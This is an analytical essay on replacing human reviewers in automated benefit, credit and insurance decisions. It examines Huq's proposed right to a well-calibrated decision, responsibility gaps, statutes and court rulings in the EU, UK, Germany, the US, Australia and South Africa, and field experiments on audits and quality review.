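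American sentencing gives some evidence of how large such differences can be. In 2005 the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Huq reports that differences between judges then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and that some studies also found wider racial disparities. Some of the increase may be justified, because judges may have been responding to real differences between offenders, but Huq doubts that this explains much of it.

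### A right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq's main objection to a right to a human decision starts from what the right could mean. People choose a system's data, goal and design, so every machine decision already involves people. The right must therefore require a person to step in after the system has classified someone. Huq considers whether accuracy, the interests of the affected person, the way a state ought to act, or the wider effects on society could justify this requirement, and concludes that none supports a general right.

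Part of his argument is that human review often creates more errors than it corrects. Limiting review to people who complain does not solve the problem, because people with weak cases complain too. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 people's claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the people wrongly refused appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, officials correct 30 errors. If 2% of the 9,000 people correctly refused also appeal and 20% of those appeals succeed, officials create 36 new errors.

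Errors have risen by six, but an agency might still accept the exchange, since 30 people get help they need and 36 get money they should not have. Huq would reply that undeserved payments may use up money that could have gone to someone needier. People are also unequally able to appeal. The essay in Psyche, a short version of Huq's argument, considers predicted exam grades that favour wealthier schools. Wealthier families would probably challenge more of the low grades, while the undeserved high grades stayed in place.

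Huq also thinks a human often has nothing to add. Under a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, it doesn't matter that a driver was careful, although it would matter if the law said "drive reasonably". Many benefit rules resemble the speed limit. If a system's data leave out a fact that does matter, Huq would rather add it for everyone than rely on each person to point it out.

He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet ordinary industry standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. The Psyche essay proposes enforcing this right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses a broader version of the proposal, a right to better decisions from humans or machines.

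Huq's limits on automation would still leave many decisions to people. He excludes decisions that need moral judgement, which would include whether to cancel an Australian job seeker's payment. He also treats findings about the past differently from predictions. If a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, someone in another room who guesses that the screen is blue will usually be right, but only a person looking at it has a belief that depends on what the screen shows. Statistical evidence resembles the guess. Huq accepts it for predictions, but argues that penalties based on it will not deter anyone, because they do not depend on what the person did. That reasoning counts against a program like Michigan's, which accused people of fraud, but it does not show that the accuser must be human, since a machine can also use evidence about the individual.

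A right to a well-calibrated system would have done little for Taylor if the system was good overall but wrong about her. Huq accepts this, but argues that an error does not by itself prove that anyone has wronged her, just as the standard of proof in criminal trials tolerates some wrongful convictions. But people who are wrongly convicted can appeal. Someone whom a good system misjudges also needs a way to get the decision changed, even if no person reviews every case beforehand. Huq's argument is therefore more persuasive against requiring a reviewer in each case than against allowing appeals.

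### Refusing and reporting

An official who thinks a rule is unjust can decline to apply it. When American states made the death penalty automatic for certain crimes, many juries refused to convict murderers because they did not want them executed. Cen and Raghavan recount that the Supreme Court noted these refusals in the 1976 case that rejected mandatory death sentences. A policy that thousands of people must carry out is exposed to such refusals, but when software carries it out, the government needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

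Huq sees some merit in the argument that something is lost without a person in each case. Human involvement makes state power more expensive to use, which could be valuable where that power is dangerous, as with armed drones that choose their own targets. Letting officials second-guess lawmakers may also suit a liberal democracy. But he thinks a political system can provide that kind of correction elsewhere, and that an individual right to a human decision is a poor way to secure it. He is equally doubtful about the argument from mercy, because by definition no one can claim mercy as a right.

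Refusal can also do harm. The juries let some murderers go free, and an official who disapproves of single mothers or immigrants might refuse them benefits that the law grants. An official who refuses privately is hard to hold to account, because they may never have to admit or explain it. A private refusal also protects only the people whose files happen to reach a sympathetic official, and the rule won't change unless someone reports the problem.

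A person can report wrongdoing without having the power to decide cases. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies' secrecy about their algorithms makes outside scrutiny difficult, and recommends protecting whistleblowers alongside codes of conduct and impact statements. One of Katyal's examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements when he revealed how Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles for political advertising. Wylie, who claimed to have come up with the idea, knew about the scheme because he had helped create it, and he had never reviewed individual cases.

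An agency that removes its reviewers therefore still has engineers, analysts and managers who can object. They may understand the system better than a reviewer did, but there are fewer of them, and they usually see totals, whereas the receptionist in Zacka's office saw the man with his two children. An institution can protect people who speak up and give them a way to report harm, but it cannot ensure that anyone notices the harm or is willing to risk reporting it. Managers may also ignore the warnings.

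Automatic limits are another partial substitute. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, recommends "guardrails" that pause a system when its results fall outside an expected range. These stop a malfunctioning system, but Santoro also observes that many troubling outcomes occur when a system works exactly as its designers intended. Its results then stay within the expected range, so the guardrails don't pause it. A person of conscience might object, though many people would tell themselves, as Zacka did within three hours of starting work, that they were only doing their job.

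### Someone to hold responsible

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) traces the modern debate about responsibility gaps to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. A responsibility gap arises when no one can fairly be blamed for a harm. People normally blame a machine's designer, owner or operator for the harm it does, because that person controlled how it would behave. Matthias argued that this stops being fair when a machine learns from experience, because none of them fixed its behaviour in advance. In his view, society must then either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that armies should not use them, because a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths.

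Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided the problem into four gaps, which Danaher lists. In a benefits system, a culpability gap means no one deserves blame for a wrongful refusal. A gap in moral accountability means the people involved cannot explain their part in it, and a gap in public accountability means no official can explain it to a forum such as a parliament. A gap in active responsibility arises beforehand, if no one feels obliged to prevent the harm.

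Institutions can do something about most of these. A named senior official can have the duty to prevent harm, records can help staff to explain what they did, and an organisation can answer to a parliament and pay compensation. Culpability is the hardest to supply, because an organisation can be liable without any person in it deserving blame. How much this matters depends partly on the value of attitudes such as resentment and blame. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, point out that philosophers were disputing the value of these attitudes long before the debate about machines.

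Matthias's argument concerns machines that learn, but many of the systems that have harmed benefit claimants do not learn. The Australian software cancelled payments because people had written it to do so. Responsibility was hard to assign in that case because of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called, in 1980, the problem of many hands. Several people may each have had some control or foresight, whereas in a responsibility gap no one had enough.

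The two problems can occur together. Santoro imagines a city that uses one AI system to coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and lets it adjust its own intermediate goals. The system directs investment to neighbourhoods that already perform well. It sends more police where more incidents are recorded, and their presence produces more records. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the system traded one goal against another. Santoro argues that relying on a person to review the results is a fallacy, because the important choices came earlier, when officials set the goals. Some of the failures are administrative, such as poor data, and others are political, because elected leaders never decided how much equality to give up for efficiency.

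Philosophers disagree about whether every responsibility gap needs filling. Daniel Tigard denies that these gaps exist. He argues that if people can trace a harm to a human, that human is responsible, and if they cannot, there is no one it would make sense to blame. Danaher accepts that the gaps are real but thinks some are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which every option violates a serious obligation. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, will fail one of them, and even if a calculation favours the younger patient, the doctor still has a duty to the older one.

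Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the psychological burden. Handing it to another person moves the burden to them. Handing it to a machine reduces the burden, because a machine feels none, but only if people accept that no one is then responsible for the choice in the full sense. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and warns that some system designs make the burden heavier. According to a review in the journal Jotwell, he focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability, so his argument gives organisations little justification for avoiding paying compensation.

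The argument also applies to few of the decisions at issue here. Whether Taylor qualified for housing assistance had a correct answer, so getting it wrong was a mistake rather than a tragedy. The argument fits better where an agency must ration something, such as a small number of homes among many families in need. Even then, someone has to choose the priorities that the machine applies, and the agency's leaders can be made to defend those priorities in public even if housing officers are spared the burden of each refusal.

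### Reviewers without time, information or authority

Keeping a reviewer may make it easier to find someone to blame, but the blame may not be fair. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes such blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Without that reviewer, the body holding the institution to account has no convenient person to blame and may have to question the people who designed or approved the system.

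So what people lose depends on the kind of reviewer an agency removes.

| What a reviewer may supply | What the reviewer needs | Nearest institutional substitute |
|---|---|---|
| An answer from someone who weighed the case | Time, the full file and a real choice | An official who reconsiders on request, after the decision has taken effect |
| Individual justice | Time, discretion and usually contact with the person | Notice before action, and referral of uncertain cases to a person |
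| Refusal | Authority to withhold or change the decision | Automatic pauses, and objections from designers |
| A report of harm | A view of the cases and a safe way to report | Complaints from claimants, and protection for technical staff |
| Fair blame | Control over the result and knowledge of the risks | A named senior official, and organisational liability |

Reporting is the only item in the table that a reviewer without authority can supply. Someone who only passes on a computer's decisions may still notice that the same kind of claimant keeps coming back in distress. An agency that removes even a powerless reviewer loses someone who could report such patterns, along with whatever comfort people take from dealing with a human. The other losses occur only if the agency removes a reviewer who has real power over the result and the time and information to use it.

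Adding a person to an automated process may not create such a reviewer. Solove and Matsumi believe that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, but they also find that humans are often bad at reviewing algorithmic output. If both points are right, a decision that needs moral judgement should start with a person, possibly with a machine's help, because a reviewer who receives a finished recommendation is poorly placed to supply that judgement. Officials in Australia are to consider payment cancellations, but this will give job seekers back what they lost only if the officials have enough time for each file and are free to decide against cancellation.

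## What statutes and courts accept in place of a human decision

The law partly determines whether an agency must give its officials that time and freedom. Some legislatures ban automated decisions, with exceptions. Others allow them if people can object afterwards, or only where the law leaves no discretion, or for approvals but not for refusals. These legal texts show which substitutes for a human decision lawmakers and judges have accepted. They are weak evidence that a substitute works, because legislatures seldom test a safeguard before they enact it.

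### A ban with exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them similarly significantly, as refusing them a benefit or a loan does. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

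An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on legislation, that legislation must contain suitable safeguards. So once an exception applies, European law accepts a later review on request in place of an initial human decision. The ban also constrains governments less than companies, because a parliament can authorise its own agencies to automate decisions.

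The wording of the ban left open how much human involvement takes a decision outside it. The question was answered in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender refused one applicant a loan because of a poor score, SCHUFA disclosed the score and the outline of its method but kept the details secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that SCHUFA's calculation is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

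The judges were worried about a gap in accountability. If they had treated the lender as the only decision-maker, the lender would have had to explain to the applicant a score it did not understand, and SCHUFA, which understood the score, would have had no duty to explain it.

This ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding someone who approves everything, the tactic Green warned about. A bank clerk's signature on the refusal does not exempt the bank if the score in effect decided the matter. The Court also confirmed that the ban applies whether or not anyone objects. But it did not say how closely a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. An agency whose officials depart from the software in one case out of ten can't be sure whether the ban applies to it.

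In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The article would become a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The conditions match today's exceptions, but a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, both oppose the change to Article 22 as a move away from a general ban.

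National governments seemed less keen at first. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where they negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed a position on the package. noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments in the European Parliament to the package's data protection and privacy provisions. The ban remains in force unless both institutions agree to change it, and on 17 November *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR amendments as planned.

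Its effect depends on whether people know that software decided their case. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, coordinates enforcement actions. The 2026 action concerns the duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data, which includes telling them about automated decisions. Under the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, each authority chooses whether to take part.

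### Permission with safeguards afterwards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and later replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, so an agency would still need legislation or the claimant's explicit consent to automate disability claims.

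In return, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. All of this can happen after the decision has taken effect, and the Act does not require the organisation to suspend it in the meantime. People may therefore go without money while they object, as the British child benefit claimants did.

Few people use safeguards that they have to request, which is also the main weakness of appeals. More people might use a right to human intervention than a formal appeal, because asking for a second look is easier than preparing a case, but the right doesn't help people who don't realise that the decision was wrong.

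The definition of "meaningful" matters a lot because most reviewers fall somewhere between an official who studies each file and one who approves everything. The Act requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets ministers settle doubtful cases by regulation. A government that wants to automate its own services can therefore influence the definition that restricts such automation.

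### No automation where the law leaves a choice

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are established, such as whether to cancel a payment. A margin of judgement is latitude in deciding whether a loosely worded condition is met, such as whether a candidate has performed well enough in an oral examination.

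Under a provision like section 35a, the computer could have lawfully cancelled the Australian payments while the law said "must", but full automation would have become unlawful as soon as Parliament changed the word to "may". The rule would not have made the department notice the change, but it would have given the lawyers a precise question to ask about the new wording.

However, section 35a contains no test of accuracy. Whether a family still lives in the United Kingdom is a question of fact that leaves an official no discretion, yet HMRC sometimes got the answer wrong when it relied on flight records. Section 24, a companion provision, partly addresses this problem by requiring an authority that uses automatic systems to consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automatic process would have missed.

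German tax and social security law have their own automation clauses, which allow a machine to decide a case unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. In practice, the protection of benefit claimants therefore depends on what counts as a reason, and an agency can program its system to recognize too few.

English judges could reach a similar position without a special statute. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, begins the lecture *AI and Public Law* by asking whether a public body has the legal power to automate at all. Courts have long accepted that officials may exercise a minister's powers on the minister's behalf, but Sales thinks nobody can assume that this extends to software. A second doctrine forbids public bodies to "fetter" their discretion by following a policy so rigidly that they never consider an exception. Sales suggests that automation without oversight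 by the responsible person may be unlawful where Parliament has conferred discretion, and that software might instead flag cases for an official to examine.

Under this approach, having a human in the process makes the decision lawful only if that person takes an active part in it. Sales would look for an official who has considered all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result. English law also values consistency, which software can improve, so the doctrine does not count against every automated rule. Sales adds that AI is not currently well suited to judging whether someone is "of good character". That reservation may weaken as AI improves, but the German rule would still bar automating a discretionary decision.

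### A human for refusals only

Several American states restrict automated denials but not automated approvals. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the patient's history, individual circumstances and the requesting provider's recommendation. An insurer can still use software to approve requests.

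Requiring clinicians to review only refusals makes sense if a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful approval, and it takes far fewer reviewers than a rule that covers every case. If an insurer approves 90% of requests, its clinicians have to examine only the other 10%. But the rule can give an insurer a reason to approve doubtful requests just to save clinicians' time. Patients may welcome that, though everyone who pays premiums bears the cost.

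Nebraska's law prohibits basing a denial solely on an algorithm, so an insurer may comply by adding a person who relies heavily on the algorithm's output. Texas went further in 2025 and barred the use of automated systems to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". None of these laws applies to employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules.

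California's list of what the clinician must consider responds to a real problem. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed refusals of more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had flagged them. A doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but a regulator would need the insurer's records to find out how long the doctors took. SB 1120 allows for this by requiring audits as well as a clinician. The software must be open to inspection, and insurers must review its performance periodically.

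| Law | Can a refusal take effect without a person deciding it? | What protects the affected person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it or the person consents | Human intervention on request, and a right to contest |
| UK Act of 2025 | Usually, with stricter conditions for sensitive data | Notice, representations, human intervention on request, and a right to contest |
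| German section 35a | Only if legislation permits it and the authority has no choice to make | A duty to consider facts the software would miss |
| California's SB 1120 | No, if the refusal turns on medical necessity | A decision by a competent clinician |

### When no one has decided

All these protections assume that there is a decision to challenge. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court found there was none. Pintarich owed tax and interest and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter offering to accept about A$839,000, including the interest, if he paid by a set date. Pintarich paid. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake and most of the interest was still due.

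Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it. The letter was an outward sign, but the officer had never made up his mind to waive the interest, so Pintarich had no decision to rely on. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision cannot stay fixed when technology allows decisions to be made without human mental input, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency formally tells them.

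If a decision requires a human mental process, a fully automated system makes no decisions. Australia's main statute on judicial review, in which courts examine whether officials acted lawfully, mostly covers "decisions", so an agency could escape review under it by removing its staff from the process. The majority thought the facts were unusual and did not expect this to happen often. The High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal, so the precedent stands.

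The danger is limited because a legislature can provide that a computer's output counts as an official's decision, as Australian social security law does, and because courts have other powers to examine unlawful conduct. The reasoning can also count against an agency. If a statute allows payments to stop only when someone decides to stop them, and no one has, the agency had no authority to stop them and the claimant should still be paid. Sales expects English courts to face the same question of whether an automated output is a "decision" within the meaning of a statute.

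Treating the output as an official's decision gives the claimant a defendant but not an explanation. English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. Where a duty exists, courts are reluctant to accept reasons that officials think of after a challenge begins. Sales would have courts relax this somewhat for automated systems, because it may not be possible to get reasons from them at the time. He would still have courts scrutinise later reasons carefully if the official responsible cannot say why the system reached its result.

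### Automated vetting in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to working-age adults with little or no income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) takes applications online and checks them automatically. It checks each applicant against government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, and asks the applicant's bank how much money came in that month. SASSA refuses anyone who received more than R624.

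Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules and largely won. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court in Pretoria struck down the database and bank checks for violating the constitutional rights to equality and social security.

The databases, which both sides accepted were out of date, listed people as having jobs or student funding they no longer had. The government expected applicants to get the records corrected, but Judge Twala held that the state must maintain its own databases. The bank check was also flawed because it counted every deposit, including loans, gifts and money that someone was holding for a relative. Twala ruled that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money to which the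 person has a legal right.

Appeals could not correct these errors, because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence. Someone whose sister had paid money into their account could not prove that it came from her. The government conceded that the scope of appeals was too narrow. Twala also found no good reason to make people apply online when many had no smartphone or internet access.

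The government accepted that more than 18.3 million people fell below the income limit but had budgeted for 10.5 million. Twala's most serious finding was that the government kept the faulty checks to hold down the number of recipients. If that is right, better technical audits would not have helped much, since the agency already knew about the errors and had a financial reason to tolerate them.

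The number of people the automation excluded is harder to establish. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the new digital process, but the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have reduced approvals under any process. The applicants cited a 2021 estimate that the system falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That figure was inferred from the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people change jobs, so it is rough at best.

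Twala described the bank check as "fully automated", yet most of his objections would apply equally to a clerk who counted every deposit as income. His order allowed people to apply at SASSA's offices, opened appeals to new evidence, and told the government to submit plans to the court for fixing late payments and raising the grant, but it did not require an official to decide each claim. He also criticised leaving officials with unlimited discretion when the two checks conflicted. The ruling relies mainly on better rules and a working appeal, with human help for people who cannot use the system.

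Twala gave the government permission to appeal because the case was complex and serious, allAfrica reported. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, described in allAfrica's *South Africa*, counsel for SASSA told the Supreme Court of Appeal that about 15 million people were on the system and that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". That is plausible if every case needs a person, since 15 million monthly checks at ten minutes each would take 2.5 million hours, or the full-time work of more than 15,000 officials. The campaigners' lawyer replied that the order would give a minority of new applicants the option of applying in person, and that SASSA could keep its online system for everyone else.

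Counsel for SASSA also argued that people wrongly refused because of outdated records could appeal and have the records corrected. Leaving corrections to the appeal stage is reasonable only if appeals accept the evidence needed to make them, which was part of what the High Court had ordered.

The judges reserved their decision and had not ruled by 25 November 2026. On that date, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that about 8 million people were receiving the grant. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, and SASSA was still running its monthly bank checks at the time of the hearing. The government has delayed its plan for permanent income support until the ruling, because a defeat could force it to redesign the policy.

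### Proving that a system is unlawful

The South African campaigners had an unusual advantage, because the government conceded that its databases were unreliable and left much of the applicants' evidence unanswered. Claimants elsewhere may have to prove such faults themselves. As Sales explains, English judicial review normally concerns whether an official acted lawfully, not whether the decision was the best one. Judges work mostly from written evidence, seldom hear witnesses and do not usually order agencies to hand over documents. Public bodies have a duty to explain the relevant facts candidly, but they can't explain faults they don't know about.

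To challenge an algorithm, a claimant may need its code, an expert who can interpret it and permission to cross-examine the agency's expert, all within the short deadlines for judicial review. Sales expects courts to admit more of this evidence and to protect commercial secrets by restricting who may see it. He also asks whether a claimant would have to prove the entire system is flawed, which would be hard with only a single case file.

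When a court upholds an automated system, it may have found only that the agency had the legal power to use the system and that the claimant failed to prove an error of law. The ruling does not certify that the system is accurate. Measuring how often a system is wrong, and whether an audit or a reviewer reduces mistakes, requires a test comparing decisions made with and without the safeguard.

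## Experiments on audits, quality review and personal accountability

Researchers have seldom run such a test on automated decisions. Most of the relevant experiments involve people, such as villagers who build roads, firms that measure factory pollution and judges who hear veterans' claims. These experiments test whether people behave differently when someone checks their work, which is useful because people design, run and audit automated systems. They are much weaker evidence about how many of a system's wrong decisions a check would catch.

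### The threat of an audit

In 2003, hundreds of villages in Java were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using money from a national programme. Each village elected a team to buy the materials and hire the workers, with an average budget of about $8,900. The team could steal by billing for rock that never arrived, or by claiming wages for neighbours who had worked unpaid. The government's audit agency normally examined about 4% of these projects.

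Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 of the villages. Before building began, 283 of them learned that auditors would certainly come and read out their findings at a public meeting. A computer randomly assigned villages in the same subdistrict together, so that fear of the auditors would not spread to neighbours in the comparison group.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Even honest builders lose some material, such as sand that blows off the truck, so Olken built four short test roads to measure that loss. "Missing" spending was the gap between what the village reported spending and what the road should have cost.

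With the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on the roads' main items was missing, compared with 19.2% when an audit was certain. Across several analyses, Olken estimates the reduction at about 8 percentage points, although the estimate in one analysis was only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

The improvement seems to have come from the threat of the audit. The engineers measured the roads before the main round of audits, and villages that had already had an early audit did no better than those still waiting for one. So an audit can prevent errors as well as find them. The earlier comparison between an audit and a reviewer left out this benefit, because it counted only errors that the agency corrected afterwards.

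But the road builders knew they were stealing and could stop. An audit can't deter people from a mistake they don't know they are making. Services Australia assumed its cancellations were lawful, so the prospect of an audit might not have deterred it. HMRC's staff, though, might have thought harder before dropping the payroll check if they had expected someone to ask why.

Olken compared a 4% chance of an audit with a guaranteed audit, so the experiment does not show what a 20% or 50% chance would achieve. Guaranteeing an audit is expensive when auditors have to visit hundreds of separate projects. It is cheaper for an agency that decides 100,000 claims with one system, because auditors can examine that system every year by sampling a few hundred cases.

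About a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but most of it was poor paperwork. Half the villages had not kept their daily expenditure ledger properly, and 17% lacked some receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft, and village officials seldom faced prosecution. They had more to fear from their neighbours, and the audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only 6% of spending was missing in those villages.

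Some of the corruption may have moved elsewhere. The auditors did not check who got the jobs, and a guaranteed audit made relatives of the project's head about 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road. Olken finds some support for the explanation that officials replaced one way of profiting from the project with another, although relatives may have been hired because they are reliable workers. Similarly, an agency audited only on the accuracy of its decisions could let delays grow.

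### When the people affected do the checking

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. The road-building team had to account for its spending at public meetings, but only 30 to 50 people usually came, mostly from the local elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided whom to invite. In about two-thirds of the villages, the researchers handed out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. Half of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, and a member of the research team read out a summary of the answers.

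The invitations increased attendance by about 15 people, or 40%, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting. The effect on theft was small. Overall missing spending fell by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The meetings rarely led to serious action on a problem, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back.

However, the invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but hardly changed missing materials. Olken explains that a worker who complained about unpaid wages might get them back, while a worker who complained about thin gravel would share the benefit with the whole village but be the only one to make an enemy of the village head. Ignorance is a less likely explanation, because villagers seemed to know more about the missing materials than the missing wages. The effect on wages was also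 smaller where more workers came from other villages and so could not attend.

Appeals also depend on self-interest. A claimant has good reason to fight for her own payment but little reason to look for the rule that is also harming thousands of strangers. The problem is worse for public registers and statistics, because no reader gains much personally from studying them. An organisation that acts for many claimants can take on this work, as the two campaigning groups did in South Africa.

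The effect of a complaints channel also depends on who controls it. The comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools distributed them. Elsewhere, neighbourhood officials handed them out and could favour the village head's supporters.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The auditors in Java worked for the government, but many auditors work for the organisation they audit. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when they don't.

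Factories in Gujarat, India, with a high potential for pollution must hire a private firm to test their air and waste water in three seasons of the year. The state already had rules to keep these auditors honest. The regulator had to recertify them every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper testing of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

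The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned each of these factories an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

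Under the old system, in which factories hired their own auditors, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system, which assigned auditors by lottery, reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more violations at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them. So the improvement came from the same firms reporting more truthfully when lying no longer won them business, not from attracting more honest firms.

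The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. Extreme readings from a few very dirty factories account for part of this fall, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for factories far above the limit, and honest audits would expose them.

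Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but only at the factories in the new system, which is some evidence that pay mattered. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeating measurements achieves little if a factory can still hire the most lenient firm, as does a lottery if the fee doesn't cover the cost of testing. A generous fee achieves little if no one checks the work, because the auditor can take both the fee and a bribe.

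Repeating a fifth of the visits can be enough to catch an auditor who cheats often. Suppose an auditor falsifies the readings at ten factories, and each has a one in five chance of a repeat visit. The chance that the engineers revisit none of them is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so they have an 89% chance of checking at least one. An auditor who cheats only once has an 80% chance of avoiding a repeat visit.

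A company that chooses and pays its own software auditor, as employers do under New York City's law on hiring software, repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Certifying the auditors may not be enough to fix it. A regulator could fairly easily assign auditors by lottery and pay them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment.

The repeat measurements are harder to copy when a decision depends on judgement. Two engineers who test the same waste water should get similar results, and an investigator can establish whether a family still lives in the United Kingdom. But two careful officials may disagree about whether someone's circumstances justify cancelling a payment, so neither official's decision can be used to measure the accuracy of the other's.

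### A quality review that did not improve quality

The study closest to automated benefit decisions concerns the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where veterans can challenge a refusal of disability benefits. During the study, about 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year. The Board randomly selected between 5% and 10% of their draft decisions for review by a team of full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

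*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the outcomes of nearly 600,000 cases. A lottery chose which drafts were reviewed, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been equally sound to begin with. Veterans appealed against the reviewed decisions about as often as the others, and the reviewed decisions fared no better in court. With so many cases, the study would have detected even a modest benefit from review.

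The Board of Veterans' Appeals told Congress that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when its review team found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent the decision back almost three-quarters of the time, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

Both figures can be correct, because veterans do not appeal at random. Suppose the reviewers pass 940 of 1,000 decisions, veterans appeal 94 of those, and the court sends back 70. The Board can report 94% accuracy while losing about three-quarters of the appeals. But even if all the other decisions the reviewers passed are sound, that makes only 870 of the 1,000, and no court has checked the ones that nobody appealed. A returned case also does not always mean the veteran should have won, since the court may only want more evidence or a better explanation.

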